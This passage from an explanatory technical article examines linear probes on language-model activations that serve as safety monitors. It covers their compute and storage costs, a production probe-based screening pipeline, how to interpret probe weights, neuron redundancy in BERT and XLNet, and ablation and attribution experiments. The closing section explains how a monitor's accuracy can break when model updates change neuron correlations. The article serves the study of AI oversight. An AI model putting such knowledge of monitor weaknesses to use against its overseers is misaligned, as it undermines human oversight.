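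The comparison doesn't show that six layers are more stable than one well-chosen layer, because the single-layer figures are averages over all six layers, and a few unstable layers could account for much of the loss. When the researchers instead stored the smaller model's weights with lower precision, most of the damage to the ordinary probes was in one layer. They didn't test an ensemble of the six probes or an ordinary probe on the six layers joined, so it is unclear whether the stability requires anchoring as well as several layers.

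When the anchored probes measured similarity with the cosine instead of the angle, the joined probe's average loss on the smaller model rose from 0.036 to 0.068. The validation set had only 135 prompts, and both models came from the same family, so other updates and models could give different results.

### Storage and computing cost

A linear probe that reads every layer adds very little computation once the model has computed its activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on 46 layers of width 4,096 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's score is a sum over layers, so the software can add each layer's contribution to a running total instead of keeping the joined vector in memory.

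Training takes more storage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled activations of 1,000 texts take up about 16 megabytes for one layer and 524 megabytes for all 32, at four bytes per number. An ordinary computer can handle that. If the researcher needs the activations at every token, a single conversation of 20,000 tokens takes up 328 megabytes for one layer and 10.5 gigabytes for all layers. Training the probe while the model runs avoids storing the activations, but the model has to process the texts again for each training run.

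An anchored probe's classifier has only a few hundred weights, but the system also has to store the anchors' activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, 600 whole-network anchors take up about 315 megabytes, and comparing one token with all of them takes about 157 million operations. That is 600 times as many operations as an ordinary joined probe needs, but only about 1 per cent of what the language model needs to process a token.

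The cost of a learned aggregator depends on its complexity. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured the time per text and the peak memory of a graphics processor when Llama-3.2-3B read a prompt and produced one token:

| System | Time per text | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With average or maximum | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring gate | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With self-attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
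| With a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The self-attention method added 52 per cent to the time. That percentage would be smaller for longer replies if the classifier processed only the prompt, because the model would spend more time generating text.

Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a linear probe to screen every conversation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run their earlier classifier on everything. Newer classifiers, a more efficient pipeline and a two-stage design without a probe reduced compute about fivefold. Using a probe as the first stage reduced it about eightfold again. A single-layer probe would save nearly as much compute if it sent a similar share of conversations to the larger classifier, because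 a linear probe uses almost none whether it reads one layer or all of them.

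## What the classifier's weights say about individual neurons

A monitor needs only a probe's score, but researchers also study the weights to find out which neurons represent a concept. Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks neurons by their weights. It assumes that a neuron with a large weight represents the concept, but some neurons get large weights without carrying any information about the concept, and others carry the information but get almost no weight. A neuron may also carry information that the network never uses.

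### Large weights without information

In the earlier noise-cancelling example, neuron A carries a signal plus noise, neuron B carries only the noise, and the best probe computes A − B, with weights of 1 and −1. Ranking the neurons by the absolute size of their weights would place them equally, although B is unrelated to the property.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same problem in recordings of brain activity. One sensor might pick up a brain signal and the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. They convert the weights into an activation pattern, which gives the strength of the extracted signal in each sensor, or here in each neuron. For a probe with one score, the pattern is

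a = Σw / Var(score)

where w is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score.

In the example, the noise has a variance of 25. The signal is 0 or 1 equally often, so its variance is 0.25. Neuron A therefore has a variance of 25.25 and neuron B a variance of 25, and their covariance is 25. This gives

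Σw = (25.25 − 25, 25 − 25) = (0.25, 0)

The score equals the signal, so its variance is also 0.25, and the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly gives B a value of zero.

Noise-cancelling weights can be positive, and they can be larger than the others. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages of two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

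Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 channels, in which they knew where the signal was. They trained logistic regressions on 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and compared the weights with the true pattern:

| Measure | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Transformed weights | 0.96–0.99 |

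Penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern, but every classifier still had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained no signal. These weights recurred across datasets, so a significance test would have shown that they differed from zero.

A whole-network probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 coordinates, so their covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. A researcher can avoid computing it by taking each coordinate's covariance with the probe's score.

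#### What the transformation can't fix

The transformation describes each neuron's activation as a multiple of the score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. For a linear probe, exactly one such description exists. But the pattern formed by these multiples shows how the neurons relate to the score, which may differ from how they relate to the concept. Haufe and colleagues warn that if the probe extracts the signal poorly, noise left in the score also appears in the pattern.

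A small error in the weights can change the pattern a lot. Suppose neuron B has noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best weights are then 1 and about −0.99, and the pattern is (1, 0). With weights of 1 and −1, the pattern is (0.5, −0.5), so B seems as important as A. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.92, so a researcher couldn't tell from their performance which pattern to trust.

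The transformation also can't separate concepts that occur together. If the deceptive texts in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, neurons that respond to length will have high values in the pattern for deception.

Covariance also depends on the scale of the activations, so layers with larger activations tend to have larger covariances. Correlation removes the effect of scale, but it is low for a neuron whose signal is mixed with a lot of noise. In the simulation, correlating each channel with the class label mostly missed an area where noise overlapped the signal.

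For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each neuron and the label. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the neuron's class averages, which a researcher can compute one neuron at a time without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the joint classifier predicts better but is no easier to interpret than separate tests. These relationships aren't exact for logistic regression or a penalized fit, and a whole-network probe usually needs a penalty.

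### Information without a large weight

If two neurons are exact copies, a probe can divide the weight between them in any way without changing its predictions. A ridge penalty splits the weight equally, while the lasso may keep either neuron and drop the other, even though both carry the same information.

The residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so a whole-network probe can receive many near-copies of one signal. As a simplified case, take one coordinate of the stream in a network with five layers. It contains only noise n in layers 1 and 2. Layer 3 adds the signal s, and the next two layers leave the total unchanged. The five values are n, n, n + s, n + s and n + s. Each of these probes recovers s exactly:

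| Weights on layers 1 to 5 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1/2, −1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.83 | 2 |

The signal first appears in layer 3, but the weights don't reliably show this. The lasso could produce any of the three probes, including the one that gives layer 3 no weight. A weak ridge penalty favours the last of the three, whose largest weights are on the two layers without the signal.

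Since all three probes have the same score, the transformation gives each of them the same pattern, (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which correctly shows that the signal is present from layer 3 onwards. A very strong ridge penalty would spoil this result, because it would make the weights proportional to (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and leave the noise in the score. If the noise has a variance of 25 and the signal 0.25, as before, the pattern becomes 0.330 for the first two layers and 0.333 for the other three.

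#### Redundancy in BERT and XLNet

Real layers are less alike than those in this example. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues measured how much neurons in BERT and XLNet repeat each other. They recorded the activations of all 9,984 neurons in each model's joined vector on about 44,000 tokens and calculated the correlation r between every pair of neurons. They then grouped neurons that were close together, defining distance as 1 − |r|.

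To see how many neurons were redundant, the researchers kept one random neuron from each group and trained new classifiers on those. With a distance limit of 0.7, this removed 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy on the tasks they tested, which ranged from tagging parts of speech to judging whether two questions mean the same thing. But a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, so many of the removed neurons were far from being copies of the ones kept. The result shows only that classifiers can do these tasks without most of the neurons.

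With a stricter limit of 0.3, or a correlation of about 0.7, roughly 95 per cent of the groups lay within one layer or in adjacent layers. This figure overstates how local the repetition is if it includes single-neuron groups, which always lie within one layer. It still suggests that near-copies in these models mostly stayed within a few neighbouring layers. They may extend further in newer models such as Llama, which rescales only the input to each block, whereas BERT rescales the running vector itself after every block.

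Different layers can also support the same prediction without having similar neurons. On word-level tasks such as tagging parts of speech, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers, probed separately, came within 1 per cent of the performance of a joint classifier trained on all the layers. A small weight on one of those layers in the joint classifier would therefore be poor evidence that the layer lacked the information. The layers were less redundant on sentence-level tasks, and no single layer matched the joint classifier at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

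#### Checking whether the weights are stable

Refitting the probe on resampled data shows which neurons keep their large weights. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, a brain-imaging study, drew 10,000 samples with replacement from its data to identify reliable weights, and also applied the transformation by Haufe and colleagues. For a whole-network probe, a researcher could compare the 100 largest weights from each refit. Two random lists of 100 out of 131,072 coordinates would share only 0.08 on average, so even a modest overlap would exceed chance. However, resampling detects only unstable weights, and the simulation showed that noise-cancelling weights can be stable.

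A researcher can handle copies by grouping correlated neurons and adding up the weights in each group. In the five-layer example, the individual weights vary across the three probes, but those on layers 1 and 2 always add up to −1 and those on layers 3 to 5 always add up to 1. If neurons in a group are negatively correlated, the researcher has to align their signs before adding the weights. Layers 1 and 2 don't carry the signal even though their total is −1, so the researcher also needs the transformation or a comparison of class averages to tell which groups do.

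Dalvi and colleagues used grouping to build smaller classifiers. To tag parts of speech with BERT, they kept only the embedding and the next two layers, which have 2,304 neurons. They grouped correlated neurons, kept one from each group, and ranked the neurons they had kept by classifier weight. The final classifier used 300 neurons and had an accuracy of 93.9 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent using all 9,984 neurons. These 300 are only one sufficient set, because the method keeps a random member of each group.

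To find where a signal first appears, a researcher can train a series of probes, adding one layer at a time and choosing the penalty again at each step. In the five-layer example, probes on layers 1 and 2 do no better than chance. Adding layer 3 raises the AUROC to 1, and it stays there when layers 4 and 5 are added.

Where the AUROC jumps depends on the order in which layers are added to the probe. If they are added backwards from layer 5, the AUROC stays at about 0.56 until layer 2 provides the noise to subtract. A researcher who saw only this series might conclude that the signal came from layer 2. In either direction, a jump shows where the information becomes available to a linear probe. The network may have had it earlier in a form that the probe couldn't use.

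### Information that the network doesn't use

Two networks can be identical up to layer 10 but differ afterward, so that one network's output depends on a certain neuron in layer 10 and the other's does not. Both networks have the same activations in the first ten layers, so a probe on those layers would have the same weights and accuracy in both. Nothing in those activations can show which network uses the neuron. Adding later layers to the probe would show whether their activations vary with the neuron, but they might vary together only because they share a cause. To test whether a network uses a neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output.

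#### Good probes and good rankings

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared the information probes can read with the information models use. They studied multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R, on grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. They counted each of the 768 coordinates of the word vectors in layer 2, 7 or 12 as a neuron. Combining nine languages with their attributes and the three layers gave 156 test cases per model.

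They compared three ways of ranking the neurons:

- **Linear** ranks neurons by the average size of their weights in a linear probe, a variant of Linguistic Correlation Analysis.
- **Gaussian**, a method by Lucas Torroba Hennigen and coauthors, assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. It adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves its classifier.
- **Probeless**, their own method, trains no classifier. It ranks neurons by the differences between class averages.

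With two classes, Probeless uses the same quantity as the transformed weights of a least-squares probe.

Earlier studies tested a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, because a good classifier can score well even with badly chosen neurons. They therefore tested the linear and Gaussian classifiers with all three rankings, their reverses, and a random ranking.

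In almost half of the cases for multilingual BERT, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking. In the other cases, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons, and sometimes the opposite happened. In control tasks with random labels, the Gaussian classifier was also more prone to memorising words than the linear one.

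When Antverg and Belinkov kept the classifier fixed, each ranking usually gave higher accuracy than the same ranking reversed, so all three were somewhat informative. But for small sets of neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. So the neurons with the largest weights in a full linear probe are not always the best small set, even for another linear probe.

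#### Why ablation can mislead

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the selected neurons in the model itself and checked whether it predicted a different word. They first ablated the neurons by setting them to zero. In most cases, they could ablate about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the error rate. But the input included the word the model had to predict, which made the task easy. The remaining neurons may have carried enough of the same information, so this result doesn't prove that the model never uses the ablated ones.

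With 600 to 700 neurons ablated, the model made many mistakes, but most of its predictions were nonsensical punctuation. Ablating the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes changed the targeted attribute more effectively than ablating the highest-ranked ones.

Ablation can put a network into a state that never occurs normally. Suppose a later unit computes A − B, where A and B are the noise-cancelling pair. Without ablation, the result is always 0 or 1. If the noise is 7 and the signal is 1, then A is 8 and B is 7, and setting B to zero changes the result from 1 to 8. Zero is an ordinary value for B, and also its average, but A is never 8 when B is 0. Ablating hundreds of neurons may give later layers many such combinations, and the resulting errors may have little to do with the attribute under study.

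This example also shows that a network can use a neuron that doesn't represent the concept. The later unit depends on B, but only to remove noise.

#### Changing the attribute instead of removing it

Antverg and Belinkov had more success with an intervention they call translation, which moves the selected neurons towards the average for another class. To change a verb from present to past, for instance, they used

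new activation = old activation + α × (past average − present average)

The factor α was 8 for the top neuron and declined to zero down the ranking. A change counted as successful if the model predicted another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute. Changing "makes" to "made" would count for tense, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" would not.

Translating the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, as ranked by Probeless, succeeded in 37 per cent of all predictions, while ablating the same neurons never succeeded. The table gives success rates for multilingual BERT, averaged over the three layers, at the point where changing more neurons stopped raising the rate. The average number of neurons changed is in brackets.

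| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 42% (57) | 34% (113) | 39% (30) |
| English number | 8% (83) | 4% (50) | 11% (83) |
| Spanish gender | 28% (77) | 24% (80) | 35% (47) |
| Spanish number | 26% (103) | 18% (93) | 33% (57) |
| French tense | 11% (127) | 5% (100) | 12% (77) |

Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and Linear in the other five. The Gaussian ranking never came first, although it had been the best at choosing small sets of neurons for probes. Probeless had a much smaller lead in XLM-R, where it came first in 11 cases and Linear in eight, with five ties. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read and the information a model uses overlap but are not the same.

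The test also favours Probeless, because translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between class averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. Some of Probeless's advantage may come from larger changes to the activations rather than from finding neurons the model relies on more. This problem affects the comparison between Linear and Gaussian less. Translation can also take a model outside its normal states, because it moves the top neuron by eight times the usual difference between classes.

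### Finding the neurons that affect the output

Arora and colleagues start from the model's output instead of a probe. In their study of how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to subjects, they measured the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They then estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to that difference:

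attribution = change in activation × gradient

The change in activation is the neuron's value for "The parents" minus its value for "The parent". The gradient is the rate at which the output difference changes with the neuron's activation. If the neuron's activation is 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and the gradient is 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and in a deep network it can be a poor guide to larger ones. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it computes the gradients. RelP needs only one backward pass per example.

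They then tested the selected neurons by intervening on the original model. They kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set the others to their average activations. If m is the difference between the verb scores, the measure of success is

faithfulness = (m with only the selected neurons − m with all ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all ablated)

A value of 1 means the selected neurons fully preserve the behaviour. The researchers also ablated the selected neurons alone, which should remove the behaviour. About 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) came close to the ideal result on both tests.

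In their main tests, Arora and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with averages because setting neurons to zero can produce activations outside the normal range. Averages reduce this problem but can still produce unusual combinations of activations. The test sentences followed four simple templates. Within a template, many activations probably vary little, so replacing them with averages may disturb the model less than it would in ordinary text.

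In another experiment, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. For five of the six, scaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the neurons for Texas, for example, the model named the capital of another state. They also studied a single neuron in layer 23 on 50 such questions. On most of them, scaling its activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

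Attribution gives much more direct evidence that the network uses a neuron than a probe's weights do, but only for a particular output. A researcher studying deception would first need to define an output that measures it, which is harder than comparing "is" with "are". Attribution also doesn't show what a neuron represents. For that, Arora and colleagues relied on automatically written descriptions, then checked whether scaling the neurons had the expected effects.

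### What a monitor needs

A defender of whole-network probes can reply that a monitor needs to predict reliably, not explain what each neuron does. Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain perform a function, and could do serious harm by relying on a classifier's weights. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate mainly needs to decode brain activity accurately. For a monitor, the weight on neuron B is useful because it removes noise, and it doesn't matter which of several copies the probe reads.

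This is a good defence as long as the relationships between neurons stay the same. If an update to the model stopped A and B from sharing their noise, subtracting B would add noise instead of removing it. The AUROC of A − B would fall from 1 to 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of A alone. Signals that the network doesn't use may be especially likely to change, because further training could alter them without affecting the model's output. The developer can detect such failures by testing the monitor on new labelled examples after each update, without knowing what any individual neuron represents.
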